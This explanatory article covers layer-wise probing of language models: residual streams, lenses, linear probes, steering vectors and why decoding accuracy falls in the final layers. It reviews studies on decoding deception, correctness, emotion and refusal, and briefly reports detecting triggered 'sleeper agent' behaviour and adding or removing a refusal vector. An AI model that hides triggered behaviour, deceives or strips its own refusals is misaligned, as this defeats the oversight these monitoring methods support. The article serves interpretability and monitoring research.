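# Why concepts become harder to decode in a language model's later layers, and which layers to monitor and steer

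## Layers, probes and steering vectors

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It computes each prediction through several dozen layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. Researchers can often use very simple tools to recover concepts from those numbers, such as whether a statement is true, whether a reply is deceptive or what emotion a passage expresses. The tools' performance usually improves through the early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle or later part of the network, and falls somewhat before the output. The fall is puzzling because the later layers build on everything the earlier ones computed. It also matters in practice, because anyone who wants to detect deception inside a model, or change the model's behavior by editing its internal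 numbers, has to choose a layer.

### The residual stream

A model first cuts its input into tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model then looks up a vector for each token, the embedding, and this vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream. Every layer computes an update and adds it to what is already there:

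hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

Here hₗ is the activation after layer l, and blockₗ is everything that layer computes. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that hₗ is the embedding plus the outputs of layers 1 to l. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and the layers exchange information only through it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. The paper reports hints that some components delete information by reading a signal and adding its negative.

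Each block has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention copies information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one, so hₗ₋₁ inside the block means the activations of all tokens up to that point. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose vector may start out with features of both sports and animals, and may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. The MLP is a small network that works on each token separately. MLPs often transform features and retrieve facts, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals.

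After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each token's score is the dot product of its row with the rescaled activation, so it is a linear reading of that activation. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities.

Models have different numbers of layers, so comparisons between them use relative depth. Layer 8 of 32 and layer 20 of 80 are both at a relative depth of 0.25.

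### Two lenses that read tokens

Because every layer's activation has the same length, a researcher can apply the final normalization and the unembedding to hₗ from a middle layer and see which tokens score highest. This method, called the logit lens, is mathematically equivalent to setting the updates of all remaining layers to zero.

The method works reasonably well on some models and badly on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that for two models, BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often just the input token again. The unembedding fits the format of the last layer, and middle layers may use a different one. Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer:

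TunedLens(hₗ) = LogitLens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

They fit the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ to bring the resulting prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. This requires only ordinary, unlabeled text. But Barez and colleagues point out that a lens fitted to the final prediction may hide intermediate steps of the computation.

Both lenses return tokens, so they can miss concepts like deception that don't correspond to a single token. For example, a model can process a false statement without being about to write the word "false". Detecting such concepts requires a tool fitted to labeled examples.

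### One probe per layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine. The classifiers never influence the network. They only measure it. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector of weights and adds a constant,

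score = w · h + b,

and a high score means that the concept is probably present. Since w has one entry for each dimension of the activation, it is also a direction in the space of activations.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, provide a good case to walk through. Their main model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. Their simplest dataset comes from Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, and consists of true and false sentences on the pattern "The city of Paris is in France." The procedure runs as follows:

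1. Run the model on every sentence and save the activation at the final token after each layer. Attention in these models looks only backward, so the final token is the one position that can draw on the whole sentence.
2. Set some of the sentences aside for testing.
3. At each layer, subtract the average training activation and fit w by logistic regression, which chooses the weights that make the true/false labels most probable.
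4. Score the held-out sentences and compute the AUROC.

The result is 32 probes and 32 scores, and plotting the scores against relative depth gives a depth curve.

Step 2 is essential. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets has only 354 sentences, and a linear probe with 4,096 weights can almost always separate that many points perfectly, even if the labels are random. Its accuracy on the training sentences therefore means very little. Barez and colleagues recommend a further check, the control task, in which the researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels and compares the two accuracies.

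On the city sentences, Poulis and colleagues' probes were nearly perfect from layer 8, a quarter of the way up the model, onward. But when they applied the same probes to negated sentences, such as "The city of Boston is not in Australia", those from layers 4 to 10 scored an AUROC near 0, ranking almost every false sentence above almost every true one. Marks and Tegmark had suggested a feature that would produce this inversion, a close association between the city and the country, which accompanies truth in plain sentences and falsehood in negated ones. The inversion disappears in the middle layers. A depth curve therefore describes a concept only as a particular dataset defines it, and a probe can score nearly perfectly by detecting a different concept that happens to match the labels.

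### Directions for reading and for steering

Taking a difference of means is a simpler way to get a direction than logistic regression. The difference-of-means vector is the average activation of the true sentences minus the average activation of the false ones, and computing it requires no optimization.

A logistic probe and the difference of means can give different directions. Suppose a model represents truth along (1, 0) and sentence length along (1, 1). If length is unrelated to truth in the data, the difference of means is (1, 0). This makes a noisy probe, since long sentences also raise its score. The weights (1, −1) work better because they respond to truth and cancel length exactly. A logistic probe will tilt toward these weights, as will the corrected difference of means that Marks and Tegmark use for data resembling the training set, which multiplies the vector by the inverse of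 the within-class covariance matrix. The tilt improves the probe's readings, but (1, −1) is not the direction along which the model represents truth, and adding it to an activation would also change the length signal. Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes generalized about as well as the alternatives, and that the difference-of-means directions had more causal influence on the model's output.

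That influence is what steering relies on. To steer a model, a researcher picks a layer and adds a vector to the activation while the model is generating text:

h̃ₗ = hₗ + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. v is often a difference-of-means vector or the weights of a probe. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal vector, the mean activation on prompts that a model refuses minus the mean on matched prompts that it answers. Adding or removing this vector can strongly change how often the model refuses. Because the stream is a running sum, a vector added at one layer carries into all later layers and changes what they compute. Most of the network is still to come at layer 5 and almost none at layer 30, so the best layer for steering need not be the best layer for reading a concept.

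### Separation and AUROC

AUROC is convenient but compresses differences near the top of its range. The separation d′ does not. It is the distance between the average scores of the two classes, divided by the standard deviation within a class. If both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the two measures are linked by

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The formula, which Irwin and Hautus (2015), in *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images*, state for diagnostic tests in general, follows in one step. Draw one positive and one negative example at random. In units of the standard deviation, the difference between their scores has mean d′ and variance 2, and AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero. For classes of unequal spread, Selker, van den Bergh and colleagues (2019), in *Parsimonious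 estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings*, give Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), with the gap μ and the positive class's standard deviation σ both in units of the negative class's standard deviation.

A late-layer decline that looks trivial in AUROC can seriously weaken a monitor. A separation (d′) of 4 gives an AUROC of 0.998 and a separation of 3 gives about 0.98, which are hard to tell apart on a plot. But under the same assumptions, a monitor that must keep false alarms to 1% of harmless texts catches about 95% of harmful texts at d′ = 4 and only 75% at d′ = 3.

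### Information and access

How can a score rise with depth at all? Each layer is a fixed function of the layer before it, and a fixed function cannot create information about its input. The formal statement is the data processing inequality: if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries at most as much information about X as Y does. Whatever the activations at layer 20 reveal about the text, the activations at layer 10 already contained. (This holds for all tokens taken together. A single token's activation can gain information, because attention brings it in from other tokens, and some of the early rise in a probe at the final token may have this source.)

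Alain and Bengio encountered the same puzzle in image networks. They trained probes to name the object in a picture from different layers of ResNet-50. The probes' error rate on test images fell almost steadily, from 99% on the raw input to 31% after the last block. Since layers can't add information about the picture, the probes improved because the information already there became easier for a linear classifier to use.

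For example, suppose a layer stores two yes/no facts, a and b, as 0 or 1 on separate axes, and the concept is "exactly one of them holds". No linear probe can classify all four cases correctly. If the next layer multiplies the two facts and writes the product ab on a third axis, then a + b − 2ab equals 1 exactly when the concept is present, so a linear probe can make no mistakes. The second layer adds no information, but it does the multiplication that the linear probe can't. A nonlinear probe could do the multiplication itself and score perfectly one layer earlier, but its success would be partly due to the probe's own computation, which is the usual reason for preferring linear probes.

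Object labels become steadily easier to decode through the layers of ResNet-50 because training an image classifier directly pushes the last layer to make those labels linearly separable. Training a language model pushes the last layer to predict next tokens instead, so truth or deception won't necessarily be as easy to decode there as in the middle layers.

### What a falling score can mean

Information can become harder to access without any of it being lost, just as it can become easier to access without any being added. A drop in a probe's score between two layers has at least three possible explanations.

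The model may have removed the concept. A later block can cancel what an earlier block wrote, and then no probe of any kind will find the concept at that token, although a copy may remain at another token.

The concept may have moved to another direction. A probe trained at the earlier layer then fails at the later one, but a new probe trained there succeeds. A depth curve uses a new probe at every layer, so a shift that is the same for every example cannot by itself produce a late-layer decline. A decline could occur if, for instance, the direction came to vary with the topic, because no single w would then fit all the examples.

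Other signals may also obscure the concept. The average scores of the two classes stay as far apart as before, but scores within each class spread out because unrelated features now vary more along the probe's direction. Superposition is one possible source of this interference. If the averages are 6 units apart and the standard deviation within each class grows from 2 to 3, d′ falls from 3 to 2 and AUROC from 0.98 to 0.92. A probe that corrects for the covariance can recover part of this loss when the interfering features' directions differ from the concept's.

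A single score cannot distinguish these cases, so Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from low accuracy that a model does not encode a property.

High probe accuracy shows that a concept can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore what the probe picks up. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output responds. Marks and Tegmark ran Llama-2-13B on a prompt ending with the true claim that Toronto is in Canada, and saved the activations. They then ran it on the same prompt with Chicago in place of Toronto, swapped in the saved activations one at a time, and measured how far each swap moved the model's answer from "FALSE" toward "TRUE". Activations at the end of the statement, including its closing punctuation, were among those that mattered, so they trained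 their probes there. Another test deletes the probe's direction from the activation and checks whether behavior changes. If it does, the model was probably using that information, but if it doesn't, the model may still hold a redundant copy elsewhere.

Being able to decode a concept can be enough to monitor it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A difference-of-means vector, built from a few question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger, detected the triggered behavior with an AUROC above 0.99. Detection didn't require knowing whether the model relied on that direction. Steering requires more, because adding a vector changes the output only if the rest of the network responds to it.

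## How well concepts can be read at each depth

Researchers have measured how well they can decode deception, factual correctness, refusal, emotion and the labels of dozens of ordinary text-classification tasks at different layers. Most of the resulting curves fall toward the end, by about one percentage point in some models and twelve in others. A few stay level through the last layer measured, and at least one is highest at the model's final layer. This variation comes partly from real differences between concepts and models and partly from how the researchers measured.

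### Deception and wrong answers

In *Caught in the Act* (2025), Boxo, Yoo and colleagues looked for deception in six models built on Qwen2.5, with 1.5 to 14 billion (B) parameters. Each model wrote arguments for correct and incorrect answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. A logistic probe at each layer then classified the arguments as honest or deceptive from the activation at the final token. Accuracy was near chance level (50%) in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network, and then declined slightly, though the paper plots this decline without giving its size. At their best layers, the probes reached about 80% in the ordinary 7B and 14B models and 90% in a 7B model trained to reason.

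Boxo and colleagues asked these models to produce wrong arguments, and they accept that this may not capture true deception. A probe could do well here just by detecting that an argument is bad.

*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (Marín, 2026) reports exact figures for a related concept, whether an answer is correct. Marín wrote 300 questions on financial, medical and transport rules, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One question asks whether a retired client of 68 should choose high-yield bonds or treasury bonds. Marín ran the model on each question once with each answer appended and saved the activation at the answer token. Marín then trained a logistic probe to separate the correct runs from the incorrect ones and scored it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the examples into five parts and tests each part with a probe trained on the other four.

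In all six models with usable data, decoding accuracy started at chance, peaked between 21% and 52% of the way through the layers, and ended 0.07 to 0.12 below its peak. It fell from a peak of 0.85 to 0.76 in LLaMA-2 13B, and from 0.74 to 0.62 in Llama 3.2 1B.

These falls are larger than they look. If the scores in both classes follow normal distributions with equal variance, the best cutoff lies halfway between the two means, d′/2 standard deviations from each, so

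accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

An accuracy of 0.85 then corresponds to a separation of 2.07, and 0.76 to a separation of 1.41. From the best layer to the last, LLaMA-2 13B loses about a third of its separation, Mistral 7B about a quarter, and Llama 3.2 1B about half.

The fall may depend on how many subjects a single probe has to cover. When Marín trained and tested probes within one subject area, their AUROC was near-perfect from the early middle layers onward. Probes trained on transport and tested on either of the other subjects, or the reverse, scored only 0.52 to 0.74. The decline was measured with a single probe covering all three subjects. A probe for one subject might lose less, but the within-subject AUROCs are too close to 1 to tell.

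### Emotions and ordinary text tasks

For emotion, the study with the most data found a very small fall. Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, assembled about 400,000 Reddit-style posts and used a language model to label each with one of six emotions or as neutral. They trained probes at five depths:

| Relative depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
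| 0.25 | 0.636 | 0.736 |
| 0.50 | 0.721 | 0.776 |
| 0.75 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
| 1.00 | 0.788 | 0.767 |

The drops are about one percentage point in both models. With roughly 21,000 posts in the test set, they are probably not due to sampling noise alone, but they are too small to matter much when choosing a layer. The design may understate the drops, because the probes were small neural networks, which can recover information that a linear probe would miss, and because only five depths were tested, so the true peak could lie at an untested layer.

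Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, used linear probes at every layer of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B to tell apart ten emotions, with 400 short descriptions of each. Accuracy on held-out texts was highest at layer 11 of 28, at 63.6%. It was broadly similar from layer 8 to layer 17, then declined toward the end. Some of the errors come from nearly identical emotions, since even a probe that only had to separate "afraid" from "terrified" reached just 60.3%.

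The pattern extends well beyond safety-related concepts. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a whole text, from each layer on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. This held for models that predict the next token, such as Pythia and Llama 3, for Mamba, which has no attention, and for BERT, which learns by filling in missing words.

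A late-layer decline in accuracy is common in language models but is not a general property of deep networks. Skean and colleagues probed five vision transformers, and in four of them accuracy rose all the way to the final layers, much as it did in Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50. The exception was AIM, which learns by predicting the next patch of an image and whose accuracy peaked at intermediate layers.

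### Curves that stay level or rise

The largest model with a published curve among these studies shows no decline. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 100 prompts that conflict mildly with its trained values, usually by asking for the wrong tone or emphasis in an everyday situation. The model asked a clarifying question in response to 42 prompts and answered the other 58 directly or in some other way. The probe had to predict from the activation at the last prompt token whether the model would ask a clarifying question.

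Jalal-Kamali reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5 even when one class is larger. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0 and 0.74 at layer 20, then stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. With 100 prompts, the standard error is nearly 0.04, so the differences within that last range are too small to distinguish from noise, and a decline of a few hundredths could go undetected. The study also measured only every fourth layer, ending at layer 76, so it would miss a drop confined to the network's final three layers.

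In a second exception, probe accuracy peaks at the last layer. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, many about events after its training data ended. The model refused 147 of them and answered 402 incorrectly. Among these 549 questions, a probe on the last prompt token predicted whether the model would refuse or answer incorrectly, and was most accurate at layer 28 of 28, at 89.4%. All 147 refusals came on questions about recent events, which the probe could have learned to recognize, but its accuracy among those questions alone was still 87.0%, again at layer 28.

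Kazei's "layer 28" is the activation after the final normalization, whereas other layers are read without it. The normalization hardly affects accuracy, since a probe fitted before it scored 88.9%. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals open with the same phrase, "As of my knowledge cutoff", so predicting a refusal at the last prompt token is close to predicting the next token. Probes for other labels in the same model peaked earlier, at layer 18 for whether the answer would be correct and at layer 13 for whether the question concerned events after the cutoff. In Gemma 2 2B, the refusal probe also peaked before the final layer, at layer 19 of 26.

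The sharpest reported drop probably doesn't mean that the concept became harder to decode. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) studied valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. For each of 171 emotions, they averaged a model's activations over nine stories and removed components that also varied among neutral texts. They then found the first principal component of the 171 resulting vectors, the direction along which the vectors vary most, and correlated each emotion's position along it with human ratings of valence. In Gemma-4-E4B, which has 42 layers, the correlation fell from 0.83 at layer 16 to 0.14 at layer 17 and never rose above 0.21 in later layers.

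This measurement didn't use a probe, and the first principal component can change abruptly while valence stays just as easy to decode. Suppose the emotion vectors have a variance of 4 along the valence axis and 3 along the axis of some unrelated property, such as how formal the stories sound. The first component is then valence. If the next layer raises the second variance to 5, the first component becomes formality, and its correlation with valence drops to zero. A probe trained to read valence would do exactly as well as before. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stayed similar through the collapse, and they conclude that the model preserves valence information.

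The other model, Apertus-8B, had the opposite profile. The correlation was near zero through the first half of its 32 layers and rose steeply around layer 20. With stories that Apertus had written, the correlation peaked at 0.72 at layer 23 and fell to 0.59 by layer 31, the last layer measured. But with stories that Gemma had written, it was highest at layer 31, at 0.76.

### The highest point of a noisy curve

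Noise alone will produce some fall from the best layer to the last, because the best layer's score can never be lower than the last layer's. Marín reports standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.09 between folds. A standard deviation of 0.08 between five folds implies a standard error of about 0.036 for their mean. If the true score were the same at all 20 layers of a model, with independent errors of that size at each layer, the highest of the 20 measured scores would exceed the true score by about 0.07 on average. This is as large as the smaller falls in Marín's data.

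That calculation is a worst case. Neighboring layers have similar activations and their probes are tested on the same questions, so their errors tend to rise and fall together and the bias is smaller. It can't easily explain the falls of 0.11 in Gemma 2 2B and 0.12 in Llama 3.2 1B that Marín found. But it does weaken the evidence from the fact that all six models fell, and from Skean and colleagues' finding that *some* intermediate layer does best in nearly every task. One remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and score it on another. When Bollepally and colleagues did this, their best layer scored 65.6% in cross-validation and 63.6% on texts not used to choose it.

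Picking the highest-scoring layer also makes the location of the peak unreliable. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, probed for truthfulness in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three benchmarks of natural text, the best linear probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were at layers 13 to 18 of 32. On a fourth set, of simple statements about things like capitals and chemical symbols, several late layers of Llama tied at a perfect 1.00, so the choice of layer 32 as the best was arbitrary.

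Small datasets also make the best layer uncertain, even at lower scores. Kazei lists, next to each peak, all the layers within one standard deviation of it. For the refusal probe these are layers 16 to 28, so the curve is better described as a late plateau than as a peak at the last layer. For a probe of correctness on 153 obscure questions, the nominal best layer is 7, but the range covers the whole network, from layer 1 to 28.

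### Surface cues and weak baselines

A probe can score well by reading features of the prompt that any text classifier could use. To test for this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on activations from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as it read the same 100 prompts, and used it to predict which prompts would lead the *70B* model to ask a clarifying question. The small model had produced none of those responses, so its activations could carry only information from the prompts themselves. The probe still scored 0.72, compared with 0.87 for one trained on the large model's own activations. Jalal-Kamali's explanation is that the prompts that led to clarifying questions were more ambiguous, and any competent model represents ambiguity.

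The 70B probe scores 0.37 above chance, and the small model accounts for 0.22 of that. Some of the remaining 0.15 may not concern the large model's coming decision either, because a larger model may represent the prompt in more detail.

Kazei compared probes with classifiers that used only the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the correctness probe scored 82.4%, compared with 70.0% for always predicting a failure. But a classifier using the question's length, year, subject and expected difficulty reached 80.0%, so the activations added only 2.4 points. The refusal probe in the same model beat its strongest text baseline by 7.4 points. The refusal curve, which rises to the last layer, is therefore better evidence about the model's internal state than the correctness curve, which peaks mid-network.

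How much a late fall in probe accuracy matters depends on the baseline. In Bollepally and colleagues' experiment, the probe peaks at 63.6%, chance is 10%, and a classifier based on weighted word counts reaches 54.6%. A hypothetical late fall of 4 points from the peak would remove about 7% of the probe's margin over chance, but 44% of its margin over word counts. Surface cues that remain readable in every layer also keep accuracy from falling below a certain level, which can make a concept seem readable when only the cues are.

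Some datasets contain very strong cues to the label. HaluEval-QA gives the model a reference passage along with a correct or invented answer. Aiersilan found that a single first-layer statistic, how widely the last token spreads its attention, separated correct from invented answers with an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.94. This makes near-perfect probe results in the middle layers of the same models less surprising.

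### Which token, and which preprocessing

A probe's accuracy at layer 0 can depend heavily on whether it reads the last token or an average over all tokens. The two emotion studies both used Llama 3.2 3B. Zhang and Zhong read the last token, and their accuracy at layer 0 was at chance, because the embedding of one token contains nothing about the rest of the text. Bollepally and colleagues averaged over tokens, and their probe scored 54.5% at layer 0 and only nine points higher at its peak. An average of token embeddings is close to a list of the words in the text, and the layer 0 score almost exactly matches that of the word-count classifier. The tasks differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the contrast at layer 0 follows from the choice of tokens.

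Neither averaging over tokens nor reading a single token is always better. Averaging lowered accuracy in Boxo and colleagues' deception data, while reading a single token fails badly if it is the wrong one. Qwen2 1.5B, a seventh model in Marín's study, has a flat curve at 0.50, probably because its tokenizer split many of the answers into several pieces and the probe read an intermediate piece. This is more likely than the model being too small to represent factual correctness.

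Rescaling the activations before fitting a probe can also affect the results. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained probes for 16 kinds of task, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, on 215 prompts in four models. With standardized activations, some kinds became decodable earlier than others. But these results had a rank correlation of only 0.29 with those from raw activations, and 0.10 with those from activations rescaled to unit length. Bouwens therefore compares only early, middle and late phases. The models still differed in the late phase, where Mistral-7B had a notable drop in accuracy.

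### The results side by side

The drops below are in accuracy unless the table gives another measure. They are not strictly comparable because the number of classes, the type of probe and the choice of token differ.

| Concept | Model | Best relative depth | Fall from best to last measured layer | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or honest argument | Six Qwen2.5-based models | About 0.67 | Slight, plotted only | Boxo and colleagues |
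| Correct or incorrect answer | LLaMA-2 13B | 0.35 | 0.09 | Marín |
| | Mistral 7B | 0.47 | 0.07 | |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.45 | 0.07 | |
| | Gemma 2 2B | 0.52 | 0.11 | |
| | StableLM-2 1.6B | 0.21 | 0.07 | |
| | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.41 | 0.12 | |
| Seven emotion categories | Qwen3-4B | 0.75 | 0.01 | Zhang and Zhong |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.50 | 0.01 | |
| Ten emotions | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.39 | Plotted only | Bollepally and colleagues |
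| 32 embedding tasks | Several architectures | Often about 0.5 | 2–16% | Skean and colleagues |
| Clarifying question or other response | Llama 3.3 70B | Level from 0.45 to 0.95 | None visible | Jalal-Kamali |
| Refusal or wrong answer | Qwen3-1.7B | 1.00, level from 0.57 | None | Kazei |
| | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.00 | None | |
| Whether the answer will be correct | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 | At most 0.03 | |
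| Emotion valence (correlation) | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.38 | 0.65 | van der Ben and colleagues |
| | Apertus-8B | 0.72 or 0.97, depending on the stories | 0.13 or none | |

Decoding scores usually decline in the later layers when the label describes the text the model has just read, and with a trained probe the decline has been 0.12 or less. The table does not support a single best depth. Llama 3.2 3B appears in four of the studies, and its best layer is 0.39, 0.45, 0.50 or 1.00 of the way through the network, depending on the concept and the method. The 1.00 result has the weakest support, because that refusal probe beat its text baseline by only 2.2 points. There is little evidence about large models, since only one model in the table has more than 14 billion parameters, and its curve stops just before the layers where a decline would be most likely to appear.

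## Final layers turn toward predicting the next token

The training objective is one possible cause of the late-layer decline. A language model learns mostly by predicting the next token, and its last layer's output is used only for that prediction. A concept that doesn't affect the choice of next token should therefore become harder to decode near the output, even if the model computed it well in the middle layers and used it elsewhere.

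### What reads each layer's output

A token's activation after a middle layer has two uses. The remaining layers build on it to predict the next token, and attention in those layers copies information from it into the activations of later tokens. The output of the last block has only the first use, because no attention layer follows it. The model multiplies this output by the unembedding matrix to score each possible next token, then discards it. During generation, only the chosen token goes back in as input.

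Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The minister lied about the report." The lie may matter for words several pages later, and when the model reaches them, it can retrieve that information from any layer below the last. Recording the lie in the last block's output helps only if it improves the prediction of the token after the full stop.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, state this in terms of the gradient, the signal that adjusts a model's weights during training. For the activation of token i at layer k, the full gradient is exactly the sum of three parts:

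- The direct part comes from errors in predicting token i + 1 and passes through the activation.
- The pre-cached part also passes through the activation, but comes from errors in predicting later tokens, which attend to token i.
- The shared part reaches the weights by paths that avoid the activation. A layer uses the same weights at every token, so a feature that helps at one token can also appear at tokens where it is useless.

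After the last block, the pre-cached part of a token's activation is zero because no later prediction depends on that activation. Just before the last block, information can reach later tokens only through that block's attention layer. In a 32-layer model, sixteen attention layers can still read from a token's residual stream after layer 16, but only two can after layer 30. The incentive to keep information for later tokens should therefore weaken gradually with depth.

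Rofin and colleagues tested the pre-cached part by removing it with myopic training, a method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024. It blocks all gradients from one token's prediction back to another token's activations. In one toy task, a sequence starts with random tokens and continues with the tokens that most often followed "A" in the random part. A model can solve this by marking every token right after an "A" and then collecting the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, and two-layer models could not learn the task under myopic training.

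They also trained a model on moves in the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the board from its activations. The probes did worse on squares that did not affect which moves were legal next. During training, the direct part had helped the model represent the relevant squares (a 95% interval of 2.85 to 12.38 on the study's scale) but had no clear effect on the irrelevant ones (−4.69 to 2.74). The pre-cached and shared parts accounted for the representation of the irrelevant squares, and only the shared part remains after the last block.

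### How much later tokens use the upper layers

The architecture prevents later tokens from attending to the last block's output, but their use of the layers just below it has to be measured. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) did this by altering the activations of every token except the current one when asking three 32-layer models for the capitals of 194 countries.

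In one experiment they froze the earlier tokens' activations at a chosen layer, so that all higher layers attended to the frozen activations. Accuracy stayed about the same when they did this for the top half of the network, so the current token did not need what those layers would have added to the earlier tokens. In another, they replaced the earlier tokens' activations with random vectors of the same length, which did little harm in the top 30% of layers. They also replaced the activations for "Italy" with those for "France", which changed the answer from Rome to Paris in the lower part of the network but had no effect in the top third.

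Other tasks depended more on the upper layers. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, Mistral-7B matched its normal performance only when the freezing began at layer 30. On single-digit addition and subtraction, Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics, tolerated random vectors only in the top 10% of layers. Removing attention from its upper layers reduced its performance to chance.

For simple factual questions, the changes that layers make to a token from about the midpoint onward seem to matter mainly for the prediction made at that token's position. The strict argument covers only the last block, but this pattern starts much earlier, near where several of the decoding curves peak.

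### Why the loss should be partial

A concept can remain in the last activation even if training doesn't reward keeping it there. It stays in the residual stream unless a late block cancels it, and training favors canceling it only if leaving it there makes predictions worse.

A short calculation shows when it does. Let uᵥ be the unembedding's row for token v, and pᵥ the probability that the model gives to that token. Adding a small amount ε of a direction w to the final, normalized activation changes the token's score by ε(uᵥ · w). If the original probabilities were correct, the expected loss rises by about

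½ε² Varₚ(uᵥ · w),

where each token counts toward the variance in proportion to its probability. With around 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary and a few thousand dimensions in the activation, almost every direction changes some scores. But a direction costs almost nothing if it shifts all the likely tokens equally, or shifts only tokens that had no real chance.

For example, a leftover signal that a passage is sad may make "grief" and "tears" more likely after "The city of Paris is in", with little effect on the prediction of "France". The same signal has a large effect after "She burst into", where "tears" and "laughter" are both plausible, but there it helps the prediction. Given the training objective, we would therefore expect many irrelevant concepts to fade only partly, which fits the observed falls in probe accuracy of 0.12 or less.

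*Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) applies the logit lens to Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. Across 1,000 Wikipedia passages, activations switched from resembling the current token to resembling the next one at around layer 17. The switch can come later for individual tokens: in an article about the Fourier transform, the activation of the token "musical" still decoded as "musical" at layer 20, and as "instrument" only from layer 21 onward.

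They then trained small 12-layer models with a learned gate that could shrink the old stream before a block added its output:

hₗ = αhₗ₋₁ + blockₗ(hₗ₋₁)

The gate at first acted evenly across the layers but ended up acting almost entirely on the final one. This suggests that old content interferes with prediction there. However, the gate improved scores on four benchmarks by only 0.3 to 0.8 points. When the researchers instead shrank the stream at one fixed layer, the first layer worked best and the last layer second best. They did not measure whether the gate made any concept harder to decode.

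### From the current word to the next

Researchers observed the shift from input to output years before current models. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, trained the same architecture on the same data with three different objectives: predicting the next word, filling in masked words, and translating. They collected activations for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens and grouped the activations into 10,000 clusters. They computed the mutual information between cluster and token, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

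In the next-word model, information about the current token fell with depth while information about the next token rose. In the masked-word model, which has to output the word at the same position, information about the input token fell at first but recovered in the top two layers. The translation model lost much less information about the input token. Its encoder reads the source sentence and passes its top layer's output to a separate decoder, which predicts the words.

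This comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because the models had the same architecture, data and starting weights. But the objective was not the only difference, since the next-word model uses only earlier words and the other two use the whole sentence. Voita and colleagues also connect their result to a 2018 study of recurrent networks by Blevins and colleagues, in which labels for grammatical structure became harder to decode in the upper layers of a language model but kept getting easier to decode up to the top of a translation encoder. Similarly, among the vision transformers that Skean and colleagues probed, only the one trained to predict the next patch had accuracy that peaked at intermediate layers.

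Newer models don't show such a smooth exchange. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify the current token from its activation in Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two text-embedding models. Accuracy was high in the earliest layers, fell to its lowest point around mid-depth, partly recovered, and then fell again near the end. Only the final drop clearly fits a turn toward predicting the next token. The mid-depth low comes too early, and the recovery goes in the opposite direction, perhaps because the current token often helps predict the next.

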